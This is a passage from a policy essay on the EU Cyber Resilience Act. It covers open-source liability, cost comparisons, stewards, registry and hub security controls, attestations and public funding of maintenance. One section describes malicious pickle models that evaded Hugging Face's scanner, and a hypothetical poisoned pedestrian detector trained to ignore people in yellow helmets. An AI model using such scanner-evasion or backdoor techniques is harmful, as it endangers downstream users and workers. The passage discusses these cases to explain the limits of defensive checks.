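The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, set out its own objections in *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it's dangerous*. It wanted the exemption in a binding article, with "shall" in place of "should". It also thought "commercial" was the wrong test, because some users may make money from software whose authors earn nothing. OSI proposed exempting everything that happens before commercial deployment, so that only those who benefited directly from that deployment could be responsible for a CE marking. It quoted the Eclipse Foundation, which has staff and money but still feared that the law would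 "cripple" it. GitHub's *Position Paper Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) asked legislators to state that technical support, consulting and sponsorship were outside the law.

The most serious warning was that maintainers would withdraw their code. The Open Source Initiative's *The Cyber Resilience Act introduces uncertainty and risk* argued that open-source developers dislike legal risk and mostly have no lawyers, so they might stop offering code instead of finding out whether the law applied to them. Projects outside Europe might block European users, as many small publications had done after the EU's data protection law took effect. OSI argued that the size of the European market might not deter them, because a developer in Nebraska earns nothing when somebody in Europe profits from the code. Losing this software would matter more than losing a news site, because European infrastructure relies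 on much of it.

The European Parliament's industry committee proposed a different boundary in July 2023. Its draft, reproduced in GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability*, expressly exempted individual contributors. But a project could count as commercial if it received recurring donations from companies, or if company employees were its main contributors and controlled which changes went in.

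This was meant to cover companies that publish free software, but GitHub thought it would drive companies away from shared projects. Projects might refuse help from company employees, or companies might forbid their staff to contribute. GitHub exaggerated somewhat in writing that the draft would cover any project in which one company employee could approve changes, since the recital referred to the main contributors. Still, a project that lost its corporate maintainers and donors would have fewer people to find and fix faults.

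By December 2023 Aertsen had added a note that the final text was addressing these concerns. The regulation the EU adopted in 2024 still depends on the idea of commercial activity, which OSI had wanted to remove, but a project doesn't become commercial just because manufacturers contribute money or code. The volunteer's €500 for optional support would no longer be a problem either. Because legislators narrowed the text before it took effect, nobody found out whether the original version would have led maintainers to withdraw.

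### When an upstream duty costs less

The risk of withdrawal matters because withdrawal could do more harm than the duty prevents. Calabresi's argument about the cost of accidents offers a way to compare the two. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, considers Calabresi's book the most important work on tort theory in fifty years. Lawyers call the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider" or "cheapest cost avoider". *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig, 2013) applied this idea to software makers and users.

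Suppose *N* firms use a component. A thorough check by the maintainer costs *u*. If the maintainer doesn't do it, each firm has to spend *d* on the same check, for a total of *Nd*. A legal duty to do the check makes the maintainer withdraw with probability *q*, and each firm then pays *c* to replace the component. The expected cost of replacement is *qNc*, so the upstream duty is cheaper when

*u* + *qNc* < *Nd*.

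In an example with invented figures, 2,000 firms use a component. Checking it upstream costs $100,000, checking it separately costs each firm $3,000, and replacing it costs each firm $60,000. Without the duty, the firms spend $6 million on checks. With it, the upstream check costs $100,000, but the firms would spend $120 million on replacements if the component were withdrawn. The duty is cheaper only if the probability of withdrawal, *q*, is below $5.9 million divided by $120 million, or about 4.9%.

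If the maintainer is certain to stay, the duty costs one-sixtieth as much as having every firm do its own check. A 10% chance that the maintainer withdraws raises the expected cost to $12.1 million, about twice the cost of the separate checks. The table shows how the limit moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | The duty is cheaper if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
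| 100 firms use the component instead of 2,000 | 3.3% |
| The upstream check costs $1 million | 4.2% |
| Firms repeat half of the check anyway | 2.4% |
| Replacement costs each firm $5,000 | 59% |

The cost of replacing a component matters far more than the cost of the upstream check. An open licence lets anyone continue the code under a new name after the maintainer leaves. If one competent group continues it and everyone switches to that version, replacement could cost each firm a few thousand dollars, and even a high risk of withdrawal would be tolerable. If every firm has to find or write a substitute, a small risk is enough to make the duty cost more than it saves.

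The number of users matters less. With fewer than 34 firms, the upstream check costs more than the duplicated checks even if the maintainer never withdraws, which is an argument for exempting components with few users. With 2,000 firms, the check could cost ten times as much and hardly change the result, so it makes sense to ask for more careful checks of widely used components, provided somebody pays for them.

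Paying the maintainer changes both *u* and *q*. An unpaid maintainer who does the check gives up $100,000 worth of time to save other people $6 million, and so has a good reason to leave. Suppose the firms together pay $150,000, enough to cover the work, some insurance and the paperwork, and the chance of withdrawal falls from 10% to 1%. The expected total falls from $12.1 million to $1.35 million, and each firm's share of the payment is $75. Each percentage point of *q* adds $1.2 million to the expected total, so almost any payment that makes the maintainer noticeably more likely to stay is worthwhile. The 2022 proposal could have had the opposite effect, because earning money might have brought a volunteer under the law.

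The calculation leaves out the checks that each firm has to do for its own use, such as the detector firm's braking tests. If each firm spends $10,000 on a component, and $7,000 of that goes on tests of its own product, only the other $3,000 belongs in *d*. Counting the full $10,000 would raise the limit on *q* to 16.6% and make the upstream duty look much better than it is.

The formula also leaves out accidents. If a maintainer's check finds faults that the firms would have missed, the harm it prevents counts in favour of the duty. Preventing $6 million of harm, for instance, would raise the limit from 4.9% to 9.9%. This case could be more realistic, since many firms don't do the duplicated check at all.

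Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* identifies a problem with leaving the test to courts. When either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows what care costs the other, they can't predict which of them a court will hold responsible. Each party's care also lowers the other's risk of liability, so both do too little. The volunteer and the detector firm are in that position, because the volunteer doesn't know how many firms use the library and the firm doesn't know what a proper review would cost. A rule that assigned each task in advance would reduce this problem.

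### Objections from volunteers and researchers

The volunteer has no income from the library to pay for checks or damages. Schneier, a security expert, argues in *Software Liabilities and Free Software* that free software would escape liability anyway because its author and its user are not seller and buyer. He adds that legislators could pass a Good Samaritan law to make sure. Choi replies that negligence doesn't require a contract, and that Good Samaritan laws usually leave donors liable for serious carelessness. Choi accepts that many contributors could never pay a judgment, but expects the risk of liability to discourage careless publishing and make committed maintainers more professional. That seems optimistic, because volunteers could avoid the risk by giving up the work.

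A post on the Hansen Partnership blog objects that maintainers could not sustain an open-ended obligation to fix users' problems. The comparison with food favours volunteer maintainers on this point, because someone who donates tinned soup should take care that it isn't spoiled but doesn't have to come back every month to keep it fresh. The law on donations therefore supports a duty to take care at release, and perhaps to warn of known faults, much better than it supports a duty to keep repairing a library for years.

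Another objection is that publishers don't know how people will use their work. American courts have dealt with a similar problem for physical parts, and have generally excused the supplier of a standard part that is safe in itself when another company adapts it and the danger comes from a specialised use. On the same principle, the volunteer would not be responsible if the library was accurate to within 10 centimetres, as its documentation promised, but the forklift needed accuracy to within one. But a library that reports 4.5 metres for a person standing 2.5 metres away is wrong for any use, and the volunteer could discover that without knowing about forklifts.

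American courts also tend to leave purely financial losses to contract law, although some have allowed negligence claims over data breaches. A duty in negligence would therefore help the injured worker more reliably than it would help a company that lost money because of a security flaw.

In the United States, publishers can also argue that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Courts have partly accepted this, but most that have considered the question gave software little protection because code also does things when run. Choi concludes that free speech protections would seldom block a claim for harm caused by running code, and proposes an exemption for research. Scientific conferences increasingly encourage authors to publish their code and data so that others can reproduce the results, and the threat of liability would discourage that.

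To qualify for Choi's exemption, researchers might have to publish on separate, research-only platforms so that product makers don't pick up the code by accident. This would be a large change, because researchers and companies now share the same hosting sites. The exemption might also end when a research project becomes widely used. Choi's example is TinyImages, an academic database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that became an essential resource for training image-recognition systems. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 after discovering troubling flaws. Choi doesn't specify how much use should end the exemption, and a university that publishes a dataset can't predict how many people will train models on it.

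## The case that foundations, registries and hubs should carry part of the duty

The volunteer doesn't have the resources to check the library thoroughly, and the detector firm can't repair it for anyone else. Foundations support open-source projects, registries distribute packages, and hubs distribute models and datasets. Some officials and open-source organisations want these intermediaries to do the work that neither the volunteer nor the firm does well.

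### One control for every download

A single organisation, the Python Software Foundation, runs PyPI, which distributes hundreds of thousands of packages. The foundation has staff, a budget and legal personality, so a regulator has an identifiable body to contact. PyPI also receives every release before the usual installer can fetch it, so a control on uploads protects the detector firm even from a package that nobody at the firm has heard of.

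Suppose a thief publishes a malicious version of the volunteer's library, and 2,000 firms would install it at a steady rate over the next 20 hours. If the registry withdraws the version after three hours, 300 firms will already have installed it, but the other 1,700 never will. Without the registry, each firm has to spot the malicious code itself, and a firm that does so cannot stop the others from installing it.

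A foundation has less control over downloads but more influence on how people develop the software. It can pay for build servers and hire someone to receive reports of security flaws for dozens of projects. If its staff do the checking and the paperwork, the maintainer has less reason to leave, and whether the maintainer left mattered more than almost anything else in the earlier calculation.

The argument is strongest for faults that are harmful in any product. A registry can remove code that steals passwords without knowing who uses it. But, like the volunteer, it can't tell whether an error of 10 centimetres matters in a given product.

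### What the CRA requires of a steward

The EU has given some of these bodies a legal role. Article 3(14) of the CRA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), defines an open-source software steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose includes systematic, sustained support for the development of specific free and open-source products "intended for commercial activities". The steward must also ensure the viability of those products.

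Recital 19 counts several activities as sustained support, including hosting source code, managing a platform where developers work together, and steering a project. Under the recital, free software can also be intended for commercial activities, and one sign of this is that manufacturers who build it into their products regularly contribute code or money. These contributions don't make a project commercial, but they can bring the organisation behind it under the steward rules.

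OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out that an individual can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons. The volunteer could host the library, plan its future and keep it going for 20 years without becoming one. If the volunteer set up a non-profit association to do the same work, the association might be a steward.

Article 24 gives stewards three kinds of duty. The first is to adopt a cybersecurity policy and document it in a way that others can verify. The policy must encourage developers to build securely, handle vulnerabilities effectively and report them voluntarily to the authorities. It must also cover how developers document and fix vulnerabilities, and promote the sharing of information about them. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Stewards Playbook* says the policy should at least state which projects it covers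 and where to report a flaw, preferably in private. A short text file beside the source code often serves this purpose.

Stewards must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale. If an authority makes a reasoned request for the policy, the steward must supply it in a language the authority can easily understand. OpenSSF argues that authorities can't require a steward to provide a manufacturer's documents, such as a software bill of materials, a product risk assessment or a declaration of conformity. Under recital 19, a steward may not put the CE marking on the software.

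The remaining duty, reporting, depends on what the steward does. A steward that takes part in development must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A steward that provides computer systems for development must report severe security incidents affecting those systems and inform users of the incidents. If an intruder gets into the build server that a foundation runs for the volunteer's library, the foundation must report it. OpenSSF interprets the duty to mean that a foundation that only organises conferences and collects donations for the project has nothing to report.

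According to OpenSSF, stewards have to report from 11 December 2027, fifteen months later than manufacturers. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines are less certain to apply to them, because Article 24(3) extends the manufacturers' general reporting duties to stewards but doesn't mention the paragraphs that set those deadlines. OpenSSF lists the deadlines among the duties adapted for stewards, and a cautious steward would probably try to meet them.

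Authorities can order a steward to correct a failure, but Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement. Officials describe the regime as "light-touch", and it is much lighter than an assurance duty. A steward must have a process for handling security flaws, but it doesn't have to look for them, show that the software is fit for any use, or act on a rounding error that attackers can't exploit.

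Even this light regime fits some projects badly. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports several hundred open-source projects, objects that the law is written as if stewards impose policies on projects. In practice, many projects write their own policies, and the foundation provides infrastructure and coordination. Such a foundation can publish a policy but has little power to make volunteers follow it.

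### PyTorch, a university lab and a company

PyTorch began at Meta, which handed it to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2022. Companies that build PyTorch into their products regularly contribute code and pay membership fees, so the software is almost certainly intended for commercial activities in the CRA's sense. The foundation also supports the project continuously. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) suggests that OpenSSF, also part of the Linux Foundation, might be the steward of Sigstore, a project for signing software, and PyTorch's situation is similar.

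The steward has to be a legal person, so it may be the Linux Foundation rather than the smaller foundation inside it. How much the steward must report depends on whether its staff help develop PyTorch or only run servers for its developers.

A university is also a legal person, although a lab inside it usually isn't. If the lab publishes training code with a paper but doesn't maintain it, the university gives no sustained support and has no duties as a steward. If the lab maintains an image-labelling program for ten years, with regular funding from two camera manufacturers, the university could well be the program's steward.

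The CRA probably doesn't cover the lab's image dataset, however long the lab maintains it. Recital 17 describes the benefits of openly shared "software and data", but the definition of free and open-source software refers only to software, which the CRA defines as computer code, and a collection of photographs isn't code. The university might therefore need a security policy for its labelling program but have no CRA duties for the dataset, even though the missing pictures of crouching people are the greater danger to the warehouse worker.

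A company that publishes a widely used library can be both a steward and a manufacturer. Orrick explains that, under the July 2026 guidance, a legal person that offers free and paid versions of the same software has a steward's duties for the free version and is the manufacturer of the paid one. An individual who gives away a free version has no duties for it.

Suppose a company sells a language-model library for €5,000 a year and gives away a version that shares 95% of its code. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the shared code, the company must fix the paid version or risk a manufacturer's fine. For the free version, it needs a policy on handling vulnerabilities and faces no fine. It will probably repair both, since they share the code, but users would have less protection against a flaw in the 5% found only in the free version.

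OpenSSF advises that stewardship should be judged project by project, and that a steward that starts to make money from a project becomes its manufacturer from then on, though not for earlier versions. This advice is harder to apply to companies that use a free library to attract customers to a paid service. Hugging Face, for instance, publishes free libraries for running models and also sells computing power. Whether it "monetises" the libraries would depend on how closely they are connected to the computing power it sells.

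The final guidance also leaves unclear whether giving a project incidental support makes an organisation its steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, had asked the Commission to clarify that it doesn't. A company might let one engineer spend Friday afternoons on the volunteer's library, or lend the project a server. The words "systematically" and "ensures the viability" suggest that this isn't enough to make the company a steward, but a cautious company could stop helping.

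The Eclipse Foundation's Open Regulatory Compliance working group has written a white paper for stewards. According to the German technology news site heise, the paper doesn't settle which country's authority supervises a steward in complicated cases. The group also acknowledges that most open-source projects don't have a steward.

That last point limits how much the regime can achieve. CPANSec, a security group for the Perl programming language's registry, notes that individuals maintain and publish most projects, and asks how a steward could take them on. This would matter less if foundations looked after most of the roughly 700 packages with the greatest effect on PyPI.

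### What registries and hubs do without a legal duty

Hosting alone creates few obligations. Under recital 20 of the CRA, a registry doesn't make software "available on the market" merely by hosting it. It becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. A distributor must check that a product carries the CE marking and must not supply one it has reason to believe breaks the rules.

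Recital 19 complicates this slightly by counting hosting software as a form of sustained support. But a steward has to support specific products, and PyPI accepts packages from anyone with a confirmed email address, so a registry probably isn't the steward of everything it hosts. The Python Software Foundation could still be the steward of the Python language, whose development it supports.

The CRA therefore doesn't require PyPI or Hugging Face to inspect what people upload. Both have still added security controls, which address different stages of an attack.

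PyPI protects libraries first by securing publishers' accounts. It requires two-factor authentication and, since 2023, has offered "trusted publishing". Before that, a volunteer who wanted to publish automatically had to store a long-lasting access key on a build server, where a thief could copy it and use it months later. With trusted publishing, the volunteer specifies once which code repository and automated process may release the library. When that process runs, its hosting service confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues a key that expires after 15 minutes.

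PyPI can also store a signed record that links a file to the repository and build process that produced it. Sigstore supplies the signature, so the volunteer doesn't have to guard a private key for years. The detector firm can use the record to confirm that a file came from the volunteer's repository and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the record protects only firms that check it.

If someone publishes a bad release, PyPI's administrators can quarantine the project, as they did with LiteLLM in 2026. Installers then can't find the project and its owner can't change it, but the administrators can restore it if the alarm was false. PyPI doesn't review new releases before publishing them, so quarantine normally starts after someone outside PyPI reports a problem.

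Models bring an additional risk because many people save them in a Python format called pickle. Loading a pickle file can run instructions stored in it, so opening a stranger's model can mean running a stranger's program. Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and for passwords published by mistake. It also lists the functions that a pickle file would call and marks suspicious ones. The person downloading the file sees the warning and usually decides what to do.

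A format called safetensors avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of them. Publishers can also sign models with tools based on Sigstore, so that a firm can detect whether anyone has since replaced the file.

### What scanning misses

Scanners compare files with patterns of known attacks, and attackers can test their files against the same scanners. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner had not flagged. The attackers had put harmful instructions at the start of a pickle file and deliberately broken the rest. The scanner rejected the file as invalid, but Python ran the instructions one by one until it reached the broken part.

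Scanning every upload also produces many false alarms, because nearly all uploads are harmless. Suppose a registry receives 20,000 releases a day, of which 20 are malicious, and its scanner flags 90% of the malicious releases and 1% of the others. It catches 18 malicious releases, misses two and flags about 200 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 36 staff hours a day. If the registry automatically blocked every flagged release, it would delay 200 honest publishers daily, some of them with urgent security fixes. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 20 false alarms for every 18 real ones, which is manageable, but a scanner tuned to raise so few false alarms would usually miss more attacks.

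A more serious limit for AI is that a harmful model need not contain harmful code. Someone could train a pedestrian detector to ignore people in yellow helmets and publish it in the safetensors format. The file would hold only numbers, so a malware scan would find nothing. A firm using the detector might discover the problem if it thought to test it on pictures of people in yellow helmets.

Signatures have a similar limit. A valid signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but the original may be faulty. If an intruder changes the volunteer's repository and starts the approved release process, trusted publishing will accept the result and Sigstore will sign it. The volunteer's rounding error would also pass all these controls, as would the dataset without crouching people and the test program that skips partly hidden people.

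Registry controls are therefore best at preventing account theft and limiting the damage after someone reports an attack. They can't replace tests of whether a component works as intended.

### The dispute over attestations

The CRA also allows for voluntary security attestation, which is closer to an assurance duty. Article 25 empowers the Commission to set up programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess whether free software meets some or all of the CRA's security requirements. Manufacturers could use the resulting attestation, a signed statement, in their due diligence. Under Recital 21, a manufacturer, a user or a public administration may start or pay for an attestation, so the volunteer developer wouldn't have to be involved.

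The ORC group supports the idea because attestations could reduce duplicated work and bring money to projects (Giacomoni, 2026, *ORC's Joint Statement*). The group compares repeated compliance requests from manufacturers to a "denial-of-service attack" on maintainers, meaning a flood of requests that leaves no time for anything else.

If 500 manufacturers each send the volunteer a security questionnaire that takes an hour to answer, answering them all takes 500 hours. Preparing one thorough attestation that all of them accept might take about 40 hours. If each manufacturer also paid €100 for the attestation, the project would receive €50,000.

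The group wants several levels of attestation, including a free basic one, so that projects can choose between them. Projects could decline without breaking any rule, and manufacturers would remain liable for their own risk assessments. An official from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, who also maintains free software, took a similar view in slides for the FOSDEM conference in February 2026. The official described solving technical problems as easy and getting paid as difficult, and called attestations a "real opportunity".

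OpenSSF had published a detailed objection in January, Neag's *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*. Neag argues that even a voluntary attestation is a statement of assurance, which companies will use in contracts, audits and disputes. A signed statement that a library meets security requirements looks very much like a promise, which open licences do not make. Neag fears that manufacturers would use it to push responsibility back onto the maintainers and foundations that the CRA deliberately protects.

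Neag, who advises OpenSSF on EU policy, particularly objects to stewards signing attestations. Foundations rarely direct daily development and don't control every file that ends up in a product, so they would be vouching for work they can't supervise. The Eclipse Foundation, however, wants stewards to be able to write attestations. Its *Cyber Resilience Attestations* (2025) describes a project to recommend what attestations should contain and how people should create and authenticate them.

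The ORC group and Neag also disagree about money. The group sees attestations as a source of funding, while Neag warns of "pay-to-comply". If foundations charge for attestations, well-funded projects will have them and small ones won't, regardless of whose code is better. A manufacturer choosing between two libraries would prefer the one with an attestation. The ORC group says a missing attestation implies nothing about compliance, but that wouldn't prevent this, because manufacturers are free to choose.

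Neag also notes that some buyers in the United States asked open-source projects to sign the security form meant for federal software suppliers, and the projects almost universally refused. The forms that were signed, Neag says, did not measurably improve security. Neag also worries about a draft European standard on cyber resilience, which includes a sample agreement between a manufacturer and its suppliers. Neag thinks companies will apply the sample to volunteers, who would then be listed as "responsible" in documents they never signed.

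Perhaps the strongest objection is that attestations go out of date. If the volunteer publishes a new version every month and renews the attestation once a year, eleven of the twelve versions have no attestation of their own. Renewing it for every version, at 40 hours each, would take 480 hours a year, almost as much as answering the 500 questionnaires. An attestation about how a project works, such as how it handles reports of flaws, would stay current longer than one about a particular version, but the manufacturer would learn less from it about the code it installs.

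OpenSSF instead proposes information that software produces automatically, such as an SBOM created with every build, a signed record of where a file came from, and a machine-readable notice of whether a known flaw affects a given product. In a later article in OpenSSF's *Global Cyber Policy*, Neag calls this transparency and distinguishes it from assurance. The project publishes facts about itself, and the manufacturer decides what they mean. Neag adds that the US Department of Justice has reached settlements with companies over inaccurate security certifications, which suggests that signing a statement that later proves wrong is a real legal risk.

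Automatically collected information keeps up with new releases, but it covers only what a program can measure. A tool can record that two people reviewed every change to the library, but not whether they understood the distance calculation.

Both sides want attestations to be voluntary and manufacturers to stay responsible. They disagree mainly about who signs. One possible compromise, under Recital 21, is for a group of manufacturers to hire an independent laboratory to assess the volunteer's library and sign the result. The volunteer would take on no new risk, but might also receive no money from the manufacturers. Both positions involve some self-interest, since foundations could earn money from attestations and the manufacturers among their members could save work.

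Article 25 has not yet produced a programme. The Commission announced a study of attestations in early 2026 and gave the work to the firm Null Point Studio. On 10 June, it told its advisers that attestations were a priority, and that it expected the final report shortly and would then decide on the next steps, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026). To create a programme under Article 25, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act, a supplementary law that takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within two months, a period they can extend by another two.

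### Cost, central power and false comfort

Somebody would have to pay for a legal duty on intermediaries. PyPI charges volunteers nothing to publish, and a foundation that becomes a steward receives no EU money for it. The Linux Foundation can afford the work, and OpenSSF invites projects without a steward to join. A small association of Perl programmers may struggle to provide even a security contact who answers promptly. CPANSec has asked the Commission whether a steward owned cooperatively by its maintainers may donate money to them.

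Because the duties apply only to legal persons, they could also discourage volunteers from forming an association, even one that only holds their donations. The present duties are probably too light to deter many groups, but a heavier one, such as testing every release or paying for damage, could make staying informal much more attractive. Users would then lack the organisation most likely to keep the project going when its maintainer leaves.

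Concentrating control in a few bodies also creates risks. PyPI could mistakenly cut off 2,000 firms with the same power it uses to protect 1,700 in a morning. Security researchers publish tools that resemble malware, and a registry facing liability would have good reason to remove anything doubtful. It might also refuse packages from newcomers, who have no record to check. Volunteers could move to another host, but most installers look for Python packages on PyPI by default.

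Stewardship could concentrate influence more gradually. If manufacturers prefer projects with a recognised steward, maintainers may feel they have to join a large foundation to keep their users. OpenSSF advertises that joining the Linux Foundation will make a project more attractive and increase its partners' confidence. Neag argues that paid attestations would likewise give more power to a few rich organisations.

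The risk of false reassurance is greatest for safety. Suppose the firm starts from a free model on a hub, sees a valid signature and no malware warning, and shortens its own tests. Both checks were correct, but the model misses people who crouch. The firm has become less careful because of checks that could not detect this fault. Neither the hub's scan nor a steward's policy reduces the firm's duties or its liability to the injured worker.

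## The case that governments and large users should pay for assurance

PyPI can remove a malicious release for everyone, but someone skilled still has to read the volunteer's numerical library and check that it measures distances correctly. A law can't get that work done if nobody pays for it. Making the volunteer responsible gives an unpaid person a reason to quit, and making product makers responsible leads each of them to repeat the same check on its own copy. Many open-source organisations therefore think that governments and large users should pay for one good check that everyone can use.

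### Why nobody buys the shared check

A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A correct distance routine in the official version of the library is a public good, but the review that finds the error may not be, because a company can keep the findings private and sell a checked version of the library.

In the earlier invented example, 2,000 firms use a component, and an upstream check costing $100,000 saves each of them $3,000. If every firm paid $50, each would be $2,950 better off. But a firm that refuses to pay still gets the corrected component if enough others pay, which economists call free riding. If too few others pay, its $50 won't be enough to fund the check. Refusing looks better either way, so the check doesn't happen and the firms together miss out on $5.9 million in net savings.

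A very large user has less reason to free ride. A company that uses the library in 50 products, and saves $3,000 on each because of the review, would come out $50,000 ahead even if it paid the review's full $100,000 cost. It doesn't have this reason to pay for reviews of libraries it doesn't use.

Copying software costs almost nothing, but each new user can add to the maintainers' work. Lührsen, Heimstädt and Gegenhuber (2025) note in *Organizing Public Support for Open Digital Infrastructure* that a system with 100 million users strains its maintainers far more than one with 100, because more people report bugs and ask for help.

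Governments can overcome free riding at home by paying for assurance with taxes, but they can also free ride on each other. If German taxpayers pay to repair the volunteer's library, firms in France and the United States get the same repair for free.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 with about €2.55 million, and raised the budget to €11.5 million in 2023 and €19.5 million in 2024. For 2025, parliament's budget committee voted to add almost €3.4 million to a planned €15 million, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*. The fund is now the main programme of a federal body, the Sovereign Tech Agency.

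The agency considers how widely people use a component, how much society depends on it, and whether it lacks money or has other structural problems. Its staff look for candidates and also accept applications. It buys specified work under service contracts with agreed milestones rather than giving grants. According to Lührsen and colleagues, these contracts are usually worth €200,000 to €1 million and last from six months to more than two years.

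Some of this money goes to software that AI developers use. *Sovereign Tech Agency*, an encyclopedia article, lists €1,056,672 for PyPI and €263,000 for OpenBLAS, a library of fast numerical routines similar to the volunteer's.

A second programme hires outside specialists to audit code and rewards people who find bugs. A third pays maintainers directly, starting with six in 2025 and growing to 14 in 2026. In *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, hugovk, one of the first six, describes managing releases of the Python language without having to fit the work around a regular job. hugovk also used the time to work on a tool for sorting reported problems, which helped Python's developers close hundreds of reports and finish some forgotten security fixes.

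### What evaluations have found

The Sovereign Tech Fund chose nine projects from more than 50 candidates for its pilot and paid about €200,000 for each. Its *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023) draws on interviews with six of the nine. One of the six had used the money to set up a round-the-clock emergency rota. None could charge its usual commercial rate, and some accepted 30% less. The interviews were voluntary, so dissatisfied projects may have declined.

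Lührsen and colleagues, who had independent funding, interviewed 18 representatives of funded projects and heard similar praise, though they warn that projects may hesitate to criticise a funder they depend on. Several interviewees said that the agency paid for maintenance, which companies rarely do. But the contracts end, and one project needed to find €300,000 a year to keep going after 2024.

In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) tried to measure the fund's effect statistically on 12 code repositories from four funded projects: PyPI, RubyGems, curl and Fortran. For each repository, Domenech Burin used 62 similar but unfunded repositories to estimate what would have happened without the money, and compared that estimate with what happened.

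| Activity in the repository | Estimated change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes saved ("commits") | +144% | 0.006 |
| Changes proposed | +138% | 0.038 |
| Changes accepted | +176% | 0.040 |
| New issues reported | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Issues closed | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the money made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first four results are statistically significant and the last three are not. The estimates are very imprecise, and Domenech Burin treats them as showing the direction of the effects, not their exact size.

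Domenech Burin works for the agency, but the results are not especially favorable to it. Paying people to write code should almost automatically increase the number of code changes. Whether the software has fewer faults or gets repairs sooner matters more, and the study doesn't measure security. The money also brought in no detectable number of new contributors, so these projects may depend on the same few people when the funding runs out.

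A fairer comparison would use projects that the agency shortlisted but couldn't afford to fund. Domenech Burin considered this but didn't have those projects' consent to use their data.

### Plans for a European fund

The European Commission already funds open-source software through its Next Generation Internet programme. The programme's *Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source Software Development* puts the total at €140 million for more than 1,200 projects between 2019 and 2024, an average of less than €120,000 each.

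OpenForum Europe's *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure* proposes a permanent EU fund to secure and maintain critical open-source technologies. All member states would pay through the EU budget, which would reduce free riding between them. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is now piloting the fund. Through its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, which ran until 30 November 2026, the agency invited developers worldwide to name critical technologies. It will use the answers to set the pilot's priorities.

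### Money from technology companies

Alpha-Omega, a project linked to OpenSSF, is one of the main corporate schemes. Microsoft and Google started it in 2022 with $5 million. Its Alpha part works closely with a small number of critical projects, chosen using expert opinion and data on how many people depend on them. Omega uses automated tools to look for vulnerabilities in thousands of others.

OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports $5.8 million invested in 14 critical projects, and more than 60 completed audits and other engagements. The investment averages about $414,000 per project, similar to the value of a German contract. These figures don't measure how much safer the software became.

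AI companies have begun to contribute more. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some projects might also earn income from security attestations.

### Whether more contributors make a project safer

The Linux Foundation argues that companies improve their own security by supporting open-source projects. Its evidence comes from *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026), which compares 12,863 projects by how many organisations contribute to them.

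Lawson uses Spearman correlation, which ranks the projects on two measures and calculates how closely the rankings agree. The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if they have no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 for opposite rankings. The number of contributing organisations has a correlation of 0.57 with one security score and 0.40 with another, which rates how well projects follow OpenSSF's recommended practices. Squaring these correlations shows that the number of organisations accounts for about 32% of the variation in the first ranking and 16% in the second.

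This doesn't show that funding improves security. Lawson counted contributing organisations, not money, and one company could fund a project generously while 20 others each send one small correction. Good security could also attract contributors, if companies prefer to build on projects that are already well run.

Large projects may simply attract more companies and also have more people to work on security. Lawson reports a correlation of 0.52 between the number of organisations and what it would cost to rewrite the project, a rough measure of its size. If the correlation between that cost and the first security score is *r*, the correlation that remains after allowing for cost is

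(0.57 − 0.52*r*) / √((1 − 0.52²)(1 − *r*²)).

Lawson doesn't give *r*. If it were 0.6, the remaining correlation would be about 0.38, and even if it were 0.9, about 0.27. Rewriting cost therefore probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, but something else might, such as membership of a foundation that recruits companies and also requires good security practices.

The scores themselves mostly record visible practices, such as whether a project publishes a security policy, and not whether its code gives correct results.

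### What private copies cost

Lawson also gives companies a selfish reason to contribute. A firm that changes an open component without sharing the change has to maintain a private copy, or "fork". In a 2025 survey with 236 respondents, organisations had an average of 86 private forks and spent about 60 hours on each one every release cycle. At $50 an hour, that comes to 5,160 hours and $258,000 per cycle. The cost was $7,350 for organisations with fewer than 250 employees and $557,600 for those with more than 5,000.

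On these figures, one fork costs $3,000 per cycle. If the detector firm shares its correction of the rounding error and the volunteer accepts it, the firm saves that amount every time the library changes, even if no other firm shares its own repairs. This weakens the free-rider argument as applied to repairs a firm has already made, but not as applied to a costly review that might find nothing.

The total probably overstates what firms could save. Some forks contain trade secrets or special features that the official project's maintainers wouldn't want, and firms have to keep maintaining those. Others contain useful fixes that no maintainer has time to review.

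### When finding faults costs less than fixing them

Finding a serious vulnerability used to take an expert days or weeks, which limited how many reports a maintainer received. AI tools have made the search much faster. Lawson found that newly published vulnerabilities across 14,204 open-source projects rose by 394% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and those rated high-severity rose by 811%.

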